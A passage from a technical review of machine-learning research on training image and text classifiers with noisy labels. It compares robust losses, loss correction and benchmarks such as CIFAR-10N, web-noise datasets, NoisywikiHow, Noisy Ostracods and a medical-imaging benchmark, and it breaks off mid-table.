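Injecting instance-dependent noise requires a rule that makes some images more likely to be mislabeled than others. One older method computes a separate error probability for each image from its features. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method, dividing the dataset into 50 groups and giving each group its own random transition matrix. Unless the groups reflect what the images show, these errors are unrelated to how hard an image is to label.

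Another approach uses classifiers as artificial annotators. In a 2022 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, a pool of imperfect classifiers labels the images, and the program takes each label from a classifier picked at random. The errors fall on images that classifiers find difficult, and the way to get more errors is to use worse classifiers. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, from June 2026, keeps the classifiers fixed and damages the images:

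1. A program degrades each CIFAR-10 image in one of 15 ways, such as blur, fog or heavy compression, at one of three strengths.
2. Four classifiers of different designs each label the degraded image.
3. The program picks one of the four at random and records its answer as the label.
4. The network under test trains on the original image with that label. In a second version, it trains on the degraded image.

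On MNIST, speckles can close the open top of a handwritten 4, so the classifiers label it a 9. The 45 combinations for CIFAR-10 produced noise rates from 8.3% to 75.0%.

The benchmark scores instance dependence by how far each image's label probabilities lie from the average for its class, so noise that depends only on the class scores zero. All 45 combinations scored above zero, but any difference in label probabilities between images of the same class is enough for that. The scores often levelled off or fell at the strongest degradations because the classifiers began to give many images the same wrong label, so a higher noise rate does not always mean more instance-dependent noise.

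### The 2018 results

Zhang and Sabuncu, whose experiments are the starting point for truncated losses, trained a ResNet-34, a fairly large image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the smaller ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST. They held back 10% of the training images for validation and kept q = 0.7 and k = 0.5 throughout. Each CIFAR-10 figure in the table is an average of five runs with different label errors and starting parameters. Each run was measured at the epoch with the best accuracy on the noisy validation labels.

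| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Lq | Truncated Lq | Gain from truncated Lq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 89.7% | 2.7 |
| Uniform, 40% | 81.9% | 87.1% | 87.6% | 5.7 |
| Uniform, 60% | 74.1% | 82.5% | 82.7% | 8.6 |
| Uniform, 80% | 53.8% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 14.1 |
| Class-dependent, 10% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 90.4% | −0.3 |
| Class-dependent, 20% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 89.5% | 0.9 |
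| Class-dependent, 30% | 86.1% | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.0 |
| Class-dependent, 40% | 80.1% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 2.2 |

Under uniform noise, most of the gain comes from Lq itself. Truncation adds at most half a point up to 60% noise, and 3.9 points at 80%. Truncation matters more under heavy class-dependent noise. At the 40% rate, plain Lq is 3.4 points worse than cross-entropy, while truncated Lq is 2.2 points better. Cross-entropy's accuracy varied by about 1.4 points from run to run in that setting, so the size of the 2.2-point gain is uncertain.

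Gains on CIFAR-100 were larger. Truncated Lq beat cross-entropy by 8.9, 14.4, 16.6 and 11.5 points at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% uniform noise. With class-dependent noise, it won by 2.3, 7.4, 10.5 and 4.9 points at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Truncation again contributed less than a point in each of these settings. On Fashion-MNIST, cross-entropy still reached 86.2% with 80% uniform noise, which left little room for improvement, and the gains ranged from −0.5 to 2.1 points. Mean absolute error, the loss with the strongest guarantee, was less accurate than cross-entropy in all 24 settings.

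Zhang and Sabuncu also tested open-set noise, using a set-up that Yisen Wang and colleagues had published earlier in 2018. In it, 40% of the training images came from CIFAR-100 and carried random CIFAR-10 labels. The network was small and trained for 100 epochs without the random crops and flips that usually delay memorisation. Truncated Lq reached 79.6% accuracy at the last epoch, about the same as the 79.3% of Yisen Wang and colleagues' more complicated method. Plain Lq reached 71.1% and cross-entropy 62.9%. When the mislabelled images came from CIFAR-10 instead, truncated Lq reached 79.1%, Lq 64.8% and cross-entropy 62.4%. The cross-entropy figures come from the earlier paper.

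In that small-network experiment, truncation gained 8.5 points with open-set noise and 14.3 with ordinary noise, compared with half a point for the ResNet-34 at the same nominal noise rate. The small network trained with plain Lq had time to memorise the wrong labels, whereas truncation had already removed many of those examples. Truncation therefore seems most useful as protection against training for too long.

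### Newer losses on the same tests

Many later papers share a protocol. Wang and colleagues, Hu and Ma, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues all train an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues pair normalised cross-entropy with a loss that limits the ratio between its steepest and shallowest slopes, such as −ln(p + a). The table compares the results of that combination on uniform noise with those from 2018.

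| Uniform noise on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, 2018 | Truncated Lq, 2018 | Gain | Cross-entropy, 2026 | Wang and colleagues' loss, 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 89.7% | 2.7 | 75.3% | 90.0% | 14.8 |
| 40% | 81.9% | 87.6% | 5.7 | 58.5% | 87.7% | 29.2 |
| 60% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 8.6 | 39.2% | 82.3% | 43.1 |
| 80% | 53.8% | 67.9% | 14.1 | 19.0% | 64.5% | 45.5 |

The two robust losses reach similar accuracies, but the gains over cross-entropy are three to six times as large in the later paper because its cross-entropy baseline is much lower. Wang and colleagues used a smaller network and reported accuracy at the last epoch, when the network trained with cross-entropy had already memorised the wrong labels.

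CIFAR-100 allows a somewhat fairer comparison, since both teams used a ResNet-34 there. Wang and colleagues' best version under uniform noise uses the exponential loss a^(−p). It scored 2.4, 2.8, 4.1 and 1.8 points more than truncated Lq had in 2018, even though Wang and colleagues reported last-epoch figures. The training schedules differed, so this is only a rough sign of progress. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hu and Ma included truncated Lq in their comparisons.

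Hu and Ma's two losses, BEF and BQF, combine target separation and binary reduction. Hu and Ma first choose the slope of the underlying function, a bell-shaped curve for BEF and a parabola for BQF, then integrate it to get the loss. The table compares both losses with cross-entropy, Lq and two strong predecessors. Active negative loss (2023) pairs normalised cross-entropy with a normalised loss that lowers the predicted probabilities of the classes other than the labelled one. Joint asymmetric loss (2025) uses an asymmetric version of squared error as the second loss. The figures are Hu and Ma's averages over three runs, except in the last row, which gives Wang and colleagues' results for the pairing with a^(−p).

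| Loss | CIFAR-10, uniform 40% | CIFAR-10, uniform 80% | CIFAR-10, class-dep. 40% | CIFAR-10, instance-dep. 60% | CIFAR-100, uniform 40% | CIFAR-100, uniform 80% | CIFAR-100, class-dep. 40% | CIFAR-100, instance-dep. 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.1 | 19.2 | 73.6 | 37.2 | 40.0 | 7.8 | 41.8 | 24.7 |
| Lq | 82.3 | 26.3 | 72.8 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Active negative | 87.0 | 60.4 | 77.9 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 28.3 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
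| Joint asymmetric | 87.1 | 64.1 | 79.7 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 22.9 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| BEF | 87.5 | 64.5 | 80.7 | 76.1 | 64.6 | 32.8 | 59.2 | 54.7 |
| BQF | 87.6 | 64.7 | 81.1 | 75.8 | 64.6 | 29.8 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 87.4 | 64.3 | 80.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 31.4 | 48.3 | 54.9 |

Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the newest losses beat cross-entropy by 28 to 45 points but differ little from one another. At 80% noise, Hu and Ma's top three entries are within 0.6 points of each other, while repeated runs of each vary by about 2 points. Progress is clearest under class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, where plain Lq gained nothing over cross-entropy, joint asymmetric loss gained 14.9 points, and BQF gained 18.5.

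Newer losses also reduce accuracy less when the labels are clean. On CIFAR-100 without added errors, Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of 71.0% for cross-entropy, 64.1% for Lq and 72.5% to 73.2% for their three losses.

An ablation (a test that removes parts of a method) suggests that much of the gain comes from a small change to cross-entropy, replacing −ln p with −ln(p + a). At 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, −ln(p + a) alone reached 87.3% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for cross-entropy and 87.7% for the full combination. On CIFAR-100 the combination helped more, reaching 64.8% against 60.4% for −ln(p + a) alone, but at 80% noise −ln(p + a) alone was 2.8 points better.

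Results for the same baseline can differ between papers by much more than the reported standard deviations. At a nominal 80% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, with the same kind of network, Hu and Ma report 26.3% accuracy for Lq and Wang and colleagues report 42.7%. Repeated runs within each paper vary by about half a point or less, so chance does not explain the gap, but different settings of q or of the training procedure might. BQF's gain over Lq is 38 points with the first baseline and 22 with the second, whereas the newest losses differ from one another by fractions of a point.

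Tuning can have an effect of similar size. Hu and Ma used largely the same settings for every kind of noise in their main comparison, then tuned their losses separately for the hardest tasks. At 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, tuning raised BEF from 80.7% to 84.0%, more than the one-point lead over joint asymmetric loss. Tuning brought no improvement at 80% uniform noise. Such settings would be hard to choose without knowing what kind of errors a dataset contains.

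Results can also weaken when another team tests a method. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* reported good results for its adjustable gradient limit under instance-dependent noise. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 60% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, the method reached 64.7% accuracy, about the same as plain Lq at 64.8%. At 40% class-dependent noise it reached 66.4%, 7.3 points below cross-entropy.

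### Errors made by classifiers

Researchers have so far used noise from artificial annotators to test methods that select examples. The June 2026 benchmark compared ordinary training with co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, and DivideMix. DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses, keeps the labels of the low-loss group, and treats the remaining images as unlabeled. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on undamaged images.

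| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers, low | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost on the images | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect classifiers, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Imperfect classifiers, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
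| Moderate random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate glass blur | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

Up to about 20% noise, the source of the label errors made little difference. Near 50%, co-teaching beat ordinary training when the errors came from imperfect classifiers, but fell 16 points behind it when they came from damaged images.

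The wrong labels from damaged images are concentrated in a few classes. With moderate pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, to about a third of the dataset, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. A network can learn such a common pattern early, so many of the wrong labels have low losses and co-teaching keeps them. The benchmark's makers add that a wrong label often fits the damaged image. This cannot fully explain co-teaching's poor results, because under pixel noise it did almost equally badly on undamaged images (44.9%) and damaged ones (44.7%).

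The DivideMix figures are weaker evidence because this set-up probably did not suit the method. Even at 11% noise, DivideMix was 15 points worse than ordinary training, whereas Feng and colleagues list 96.1% for it at 20% uniform noise. The benchmark included no robust losses. A truncated loss also relies on the network's confidence in the label, so it would probably share co-teaching's weakness, but nobody has tested this on the benchmark.

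### Correcting the loss with a known matrix

Injected noise lets experimenters test loss correction under ideal conditions, because they generate the noise themselves and so know the transition matrix T exactly. With real data, T has to be estimated.

Forward correction starts from the probabilities p₁ to p_K that the network gives to the true classes. It uses T to work out the probability of the recorded label j, and applies cross-entropy to that:

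−ln(T₁ⱼp₁ + T₂ⱼp₂ + … + T_Kⱼp_K).

Suppose a fox photograph has the label "dog", and the network gives cat, dog and fox the probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. In an invented matrix for these three classes, annotators record "dog" for 8% of cats, 80% of dogs and 40% of foxes. The probability of the label "dog" is then 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.444. The corrected loss is 0.81, against 1.90 for plain cross-entropy. The pull towards "dog" falls from 0.85 to 0.12 because the corrected loss accounts for how often annotators mistake foxes for dogs.

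Backward correction leaves the prediction alone and adjusts the losses, using the inverse of T. For a photograph labelled "fox", the corrected loss in this example is

0.05 · L(cat) − 0.96 · L(dog) + 1.90 · L(fox),

where L(cat) is the ordinary loss that the label "cat" would give, and so on. The weights for each label make the corrected loss, averaged over the labels an annotator might record, exactly equal to the loss on the clean label. The negative weight is the drawback. By pushing the probability of "dog" towards zero, the network makes L(dog) grow without limit, and the corrected loss falls without limit. Feng and colleagues left backward correction out of their main analysis for this reason.

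In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, forward correction with the exact matrix did very well against class-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at about 71% as noise rose from 10% to 40%, while cross-entropy fell from 66.5% to 42.7% and truncated Lq from 68.9% to 47.7%. The noise moves labels only to the next class, so with the exact matrix each label narrows the true class to two of the 100 classes, which the network can usually tell apart.

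Under uniform noise, where any class could be the true one, truncated Lq beat forward correction at every noise rate, by 1.1 to 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 to 9.4 on CIFAR-100. Forward correction did much worse on CIFAR-100 when it used an estimate of T, which has 10,000 entries there. It reached 31.1% accuracy at 40% uniform noise and 34.4% at 40% class-dependent noise, well below plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, where T has only 100 entries, forward correction with an estimate stayed close to truncated Lq under class-dependent noise.

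Under uniform noise, forward correction is a familiar kind of robust loss. Olmin and Lindsten's formula then makes the probability of the recorded label a fixed multiple of p plus a constant, so the corrected loss equals −ln(p + a) plus a constant, with a = η/(K − 1 − ηK). With ten classes, a is 0.08 at 40% noise and 0.8 at 80%. These are the smallest values of a that pass Wang and colleagues' test for noise tolerance. A larger a gives unlikely labels less weight than the exact matrix does, which may be why robust losses could beat exact correction on uniform noise.

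### Why exact correction still fails

Forward correction can lose its benefit during long training even when T is known exactly. Feng and colleagues gave it the exact matrix and trained for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, instead of the 120 they used elsewhere. Accuracy rose above that of uncorrected cross-entropy, peaked early, and then fell until the correction gave no benefit. Poor estimates of T, which researchers have generally blamed for the disappointing results of loss correction, therefore cannot be the only cause. Zhang and Sabuncu's good results are consistent with this because they come from shorter runs and from the best validation epoch.

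The main reason, which Zhang and Sabuncu gave in 2018, is that a network that can memorise its training set can minimise the corrected loss by fitting every recorded label. Feng and colleagues show that, for any T, the corrected loss on each image is lowest when the network gives a probability of 1 to the class with the largest entry in the recorded label's column of T. Under uniform noise that class is the label itself, so accuracy falls towards the share of correct labels.

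With other kinds of noise, the minimum can lie elsewhere even if the correct label is the most common one for each class. Feng and colleagues give this example:

| True class | Recorded as bird | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The largest entry in the "dog" column is for birds, and the largest in the "cat" column is for dogs. A network that fully minimised the corrected loss would therefore predict "bird" for every image labelled "dog", "dog" for every image labelled "cat", and never "cat". If the classes were equally common, its accuracy would be 43%, compared with 41% for a network that had memorised the labels. Nearly three-quarters of its correct predictions would be birds, and the rest dogs.

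Feng and colleagues argue that in practice a network may not even get that far. The gradient with respect to the scores shrinks towards zero whenever the network puts nearly all its probability on any one class, so a network that has already fitted the recorded label stays there even if the corrected loss would be lower elsewhere. They support this with a diagram of gradients for three classes, not with measurements from trained networks.

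The gradients also explain why the collapse takes time. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, a label with p = 0.01 has a pull of 0.11 under forward correction, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy, so wrong labels have much less influence early in training. But a correct label that the network has learned to p = 0.99 has a pull of only 0.009. A wrong label at p = 0.01 still pulls about 12 times as hard, so the network fits the wrong labels if training runs long enough.

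Feng and colleagues' account of the early peak is less convincing. They attribute the lead over cross-entropy to ambiguous images on which noise changes the most probable class, and expect more of these in CIFAR-100. The dim photograph that shows a fox with probability 0.6 but more often gets the label "dog" is one example, and forward correction with the exact matrix would predict "fox" for it. But Olmin and Lindsten's formula shows that uniform noise never changes the most probable class. Any early lead under uniform noise must therefore have another cause, most likely that wrong labels influence training less than they do under cross-entropy.

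They also prove that a noisy label carries less information about the true labelling rule than a clean one, unless T merely renames the classes, in which case it carries the same amount. For example, with ten equally common classes and no ambiguous images, a clean label gives 3.32 bits of information about the class, and a label with 40% uniform noise gives 1.08. This reduction limits every method that learns from the same labels, so it cannot explain why loss correction does worse than selecting examples.

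To test how much the information in the labels matters, Feng and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image between one and ten noisy labels. They compared forward correction using the exact noise matrix with a selection method that used only the correct labels. As the number of labels grew, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily and approached that of perfect selection. Its confidence was also much closer to its accuracy. The comparison favours selection, because knowing which labels are wrong gives far more information than knowing how often each kind of error occurs.

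### Pre-training and blended images

If memorisation is the problem, forward correction needs to be combined with something that makes memorising harder. Feng and colleagues added two common techniques. Self-supervised pre-training trains a network on images without using their labels, and Mixup trains it on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. In one version they froze the pre-trained network and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, and in the other they trained everything together.

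The table also includes Clothing1M, the shopping-site dataset, whose label errors were not injected and whose exact noise matrix is unknown. Feng and colleagues estimate its noise rate at about 38.5%.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | CIFAR-10, uniform 80% | CIFAR-10, class-dep. 40% | CIFAR-100, uniform 20% | CIFAR-100, uniform 80% | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.8% | 62.9% | 85.0% | 62.0% | 19.9% | 69.0% |
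| Forward correction | 86.8% | 63.3% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 19.9% | 69.8% |
| With frozen pre-trained network and Mixup | 88.1% | 85.6% | 80.2% | 60.5% | 52.7% | 61.9% |
| With joint training and Mixup | 95.6% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 73.1% | 50.1% | 72.2% |
| DivideMix | 96.1% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 74.8% |

The frozen version resists heavy noise because a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise. At 90% uniform noise it reached 82.5% on CIFAR-10 and 44.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.0% and 31.5% for DivideMix. But the low capacity also limits the accuracy it can reach. It was worse than plain cross-entropy at 20% noise on CIFAR-100, and 7 points worse on Clothing1M. Joint training did better at low noise and on Clothing1M, but fell to 16.2% at 90% noise on CIFAR-100.

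Feng and colleagues call their two versions fully competitive with methods that select examples, but DivideMix scored higher in every column of the table and beat joint training by 14.7 points at 80% noise on CIFAR-10. Their benchmark tables have no entry for pre-training and Mixup without the correction, so readers cannot tell how much the transition matrix contributed. On Clothing1M, Mixup alone reached 71.3%, so pre-training and correction together added at most one point.

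## Tests on labels that people really got wrong

An experiment on real label errors needs a training set that contains the errors and a test set with correct labels. To know the noise rate, or to see which errors a network memorises, researchers also need the correct label of every training image, which datasets with real errors rarely include. Some teams therefore take images with trusted labels and pay people to label them again. Others gather new images with doubtful labels and have people check each one. The cheapest option is to correct only the validation and test sets.

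### New labels for old images

Wei, Zhu and colleagues had people relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. The relabeled datasets are called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

The researchers who made CIFAR-10N posted the images in groups of ten on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Three different workers labelled each group, and each had two minutes and earned three cents per group. In all, 747 workers took part, and those who did more work shared a bonus. The researchers blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. They didn't check answers against the original labels, so ordinary mistakes stayed in. They then built five sets of labels from the three answers for each image.

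| Label set | Label used for each image | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| Aggregate | The majority answer, or a random one if all three differ | 9.0% |
| Worst | A wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40.2% |

Workers really made the errors in the "worst" set, but errors are more frequent there than in the workers' answers overall, because the team used the correct labels to pick out the wrong answers. The rates also imply that all three workers gave the same "wrong" label to about 240 images. For some of these, the mistake may be in CIFAR-10 itself.

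CIFAR-100 was harder to label. In a trial, workers who had to choose among all 100 classes took five to six minutes per image. In the final version, workers first picked one of 20 groups, such as fish or insects, and then a class within it. One worker labelled each image, and 40.2% of the answers differ from the original class.

Some of these are not errors. Workers tended to label a photograph of a man holding a flatfish "man", but the original label is "flatfish". In three classes (pine tree, shrew and streetcar), a wrong class was the most common label, which violates the condition required for the noise-tolerance theorems.

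### Which images people get wrong

Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors depend on the image or only on its class. They trained a ResNet-34 on the correct labels, used its internal representations to divide every class into five clusters of similar images, and counted the human labels in each cluster. The five clusters of deer got the label "horse" at different rates, which would have been about equal if errors depended only on the class. As a control, they generated synthetic labels from the transition matrix of the human ones, and with those the clusters looked nearly alike.

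To quantify this, they measured the distance between the human and synthetic label frequencies in each cluster and compared it with the distance between two sets of synthetic frequencies. Over ten repeats, the difference had a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶ for CIFAR-10N and 10⁻¹⁶ for CIFAR-100N. These p-values exaggerate the strength of the evidence because the repeats reuse the same images and labels. The results by class are easier to trust. The difference was significant for nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10N (all but automobile) and for about half of the classes in CIFAR-100N. For the other half, the errors may depend only on the class, or 500 images per class may be too few to detect a difference.

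Wei and colleagues also found that a network trained with cross-entropy memorised wrongly labelled images more readily when people had made the errors than when a program had made them with the same transition matrix. They counted an image as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 0.95. They explain the difference by noting that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures. A deer labelled "horse" by a person may have features that fit the label, whereas a program assigns wrong labels at random, regardless of what the picture looks like.

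### Human errors beside matched synthetic ones

Wei and colleagues then trained the same network, with the same schedule, on the human labels and on the matched synthetic ones. The paired columns below differ only in which images carry the wrong labels. The figures are test accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10N worst, human | CIFAR-10N worst, synthetic | CIFAR-100N, human | CIFAR-100N, synthetic |
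|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7% | 86.7% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 86.9% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Lq | 80.7% | 87.1% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Co-teaching | 83.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 83.6% | 81.9% | 58.9% | 60.0% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 93.6% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

With cross-entropy, human label errors lower accuracy by nine points more than synthetic ones on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, and by four to six points more on its other label sets. On CIFAR-100N the difference is 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

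Robust methods gained more over cross-entropy on human errors than on synthetic ones. On the "worst" labels, Lq beat cross-entropy by 3.0 points with human errors and by 0.4 with synthetic ones. Co-teaching was 6.1 points better than cross-entropy with human errors and 1.0 point worse with synthetic ones. Anyone who had tested these methods only on class-dependent noise, even with exactly the right transition matrix, would have thought them nearly useless here. The gains were larger on human errors mostly because cross-entropy did worse on them. Most methods also had lower accuracy on human errors than on synthetic ones.

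DivideMix has the largest gain, 14.9 points, but it trains two networks and blends images. It beat cross-entropy by 2.5 points even on correct labels.

The gains shrink at more ordinary noise rates. On the three sets with one worker's answer per image, Lq beat cross-entropy by 2.1 points on average, while cross-entropy's accuracy varied by up to 1.8 points between runs. On the majority labels, Lq gained only 0.1 points. Cross-entropy reached 87.8% on the majority labels, and Lq reached 87.6% on single answers. So collecting two more answers per image, at about a third of a cent each before bonuses, improved accuracy about as much as switching to the robust loss.

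Even the 3.0-point gain on the "worst" labels is smaller than the gains in two sets of experiments with injected noise. At 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, Lq beat cross-entropy by 5 points in Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments and by 24 in Hu and Ma's, though with different training schedules.

### Wrong images from the web

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, kept the labels and changed the images, the reverse of CIFAR-N. They started from two datasets with trusted labels, Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). They searched Google Images for each class name and for pictures similar to the training images. Three to five workers then judged whether each result's label was correct. The workers gave about 800,000 answers on 212,588 images and found some 67,000 with wrong labels. The team replaced a chosen share of the original images,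 from 5% to 80%, with these and left the labels in place.

The mislabeled images resemble the correctly labeled ones. Some images labeled "ladybug" show flies and other bugs that belong to none of the 100 classes, and a Honda Civic is easier to mistake for an Accord from the side than from the front. For comparison, the team also made versions with uniform noise. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained from scratch, averaged over ten noise levels from 0% to 80%.

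| Method | Mini-ImageNet, uniform | Mini-ImageNet, web | Stanford Cars, uniform | Stanford Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.3% | 64.9% | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Dropout | 59.3% | 65.7% | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| Mixup | 60.7% | 66.0% | 64.2% | 82.5% |
| MentorNet | 61.8% | 65.1% | 56.8% | 78.9% |
| MentorMix | 70.9% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 83.6% |

MentorNet is the method most relevant to truncated losses, because the version in this study ignores every example whose cross-entropy exceeds a cut-off. The program sets the cut-off at a percentile of recent losses, so the method amounts to truncated cross-entropy with a moving threshold. On Mini-ImageNet it gained 3.5 points under uniform noise and 0.2 under web noise. At the 40% noise level it gained 5.6 points under uniform noise and lost 0.6 under web noise. Jiang and colleagues tuned the percentile separately for each noise level and scored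 every run at its best epoch on clean images, which should have favoured MentorNet.

The paper's own method, MentorMix, combines MentorNet with Mixup. It gained 12.6 points on Mini-ImageNet under uniform noise and 2.1 under web noise. On Stanford Cars with web noise, plain dropout did slightly better than MentorMix.

Web label errors reduced accuracy less than uniform noise did, so there was less to recover. Early stopping could also help less. With 50% noise on Mini-ImageNet, cross-entropy lost 16.5 points between its best and last epochs under uniform noise, and 9.2 under web noise.

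However, the two kinds of noise use different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The mislabeled images under uniform noise are Mini-ImageNet photographs from the other 99 classes, while those under web noise are new photographs, many of which belong to none of the classes. The uniform version of Mini-ImageNet is also a fifth larger. Jiang and colleagues built another version from web images alone and again found that accuracy varied far less across noise levels than under uniform noise, so mixing two sources of images does not explain why web errors are milder.

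These results differ from those on CIFAR-10N, where real errors did more harm than synthetic ones, but the studies used different synthetic noise. Wei and colleagues compared human errors with class-dependent noise, while Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with uniform noise. The real errors also differed. CIFAR workers confused one listed class with another, whereas many of the web pictures belong to no listed class, and Rolnick and colleagues had found such images only about half as harmful.

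Clothing1M, the shopping-site dataset, has 14 classes, and about 38% of its labels are wrong, as estimated from a subset with verified labels. The rest of the images have no verified label, so researchers cannot vary the noise or generate a matched synthetic version. Jiang and colleagues trained MentorMix on the noisy images alone and reached 74.3% accuracy, with no cross-entropy result for comparison. In a different set-up, Feng and colleagues found that DivideMix beat cross-entropy by 5.8 points. Methods that combine several techniques could therefore plausibly gain that much, but these figures don't show how much a robust loss would gain on its own.

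### Text and fine-grained classes

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *NoisywikiHow*, built a dataset of instructions from the how-to website wikiHow. The classifier is given one step, such as "Talk about food differently", and has to predict which of 158 categories the article belongs to, in this case "Losing Weight". The training set has 73,343 steps.

A program generated the noise that Wu and colleagues call "real-world". For each step, it found the most similar text from another category. It then replaced the steps that had the closest matches with the matching text and kept the original labels. "Rinse off the paste using warm water", from an article on lightening skin, ended up under "Coloring Hair". The table gives gains in points over the same language model, BART, trained with cross-entropy.

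| Method | No noise | Similar texts, 20% | Similar texts, 40% | Similar texts, 60% | Uniform, 20% | Uniform, 40% | Uniform, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Sparse regularisation | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixup | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| SEAL | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Co-teaching's small gain disappeared when the errors were similar texts. Wu and colleagues plotted the losses after four epochs with 40% noise. Under uniform noise, the wrongly labelled steps had clearly higher losses than the rest. Under similar texts the two groups overlapped, so selecting by loss could not separate them. Sparse regularisation adds a term that pushes predictions towards a single class, which makes ordinary losses noise tolerant. It gained about a point at most under either kind of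 noise. SEAL, which replaces each label with the network's average prediction during training, gained the most, but more than half of that gain was there without noise. Wu and colleagues give no variation between runs, so differences of half a point mean little. The inputs also differ between the two kinds of noise, since the program replaces texts in one case and labels in the other.

*Noisy Ostracods* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains photographs of 71,466 ostracods, crustaceans about the size of a grain of sand. Over ten years, expert researchers collected the shells from Hong Kong sediments and identified them. The labels cover 78 genera, with anywhere from a handful to thousands of specimens each. A typing error created a genus that should not be in the list, and one class combines four genera.

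The validation and test sets held 14,320 images. At least two experts discussed the doubtful cases, and the team found about 5.6% of the images faulty. It corrected 320 labels and deleted 475 images that were bad photographs or showed broken shells. Only 2.3% of the remaining images had been mislabeled. The team did not correct the training set.

Hu and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet. The table gives the best of five runs for a ResNet-50. F1 combines precision and recall. It seems to weight all genera equally, since it is far below accuracy.

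| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.98% | 79.5 |
| Loss-clip | 95.79% | 74.1 |
| Co-teaching | 95.79% | 73.2 |
| Co-teaching+ | 96.19% | 78.2 |
| Part-level labels | 96.77% | 73.5 |
| DivideMix | 95.50% | 54.9 |

Loss-clip, which filters out examples with high losses, is the closest method in the table to a truncated loss. It changed accuracy by 0.2 points but lost 5.4 points of F1, probably because it dropped correctly labelled specimens of rare genera. DivideMix lost far more. Part-level labels, a method that trains on crops of each image, gained 0.8 points of accuracy but lost 6.0 points of F1.

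Cross-entropy's error rate of 4.0% is below the 5.6% of images that are faulty, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-trained networks resist real noise. The comparison is unfair because the 5.6% includes images that were deleted from the test set. Only 2.3% of the remaining images have wrong labels, so the network's error rate is higher than the rate of wrong labels.

### LNMBench: ten methods on seven medical datasets

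The broadest comparison is LNMBench, which Ma, Hou and colleagues published in December 2025 in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and with ten robust methods, three times each.

| Dataset | Images | Number in the collection | Source of the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Bowel tissue, nine types | 107,180 | Injected: uniform and instance-dependent |
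| DermaMNIST | Skin lesions, seven types | 10,015 | Injected: instance-dependent |
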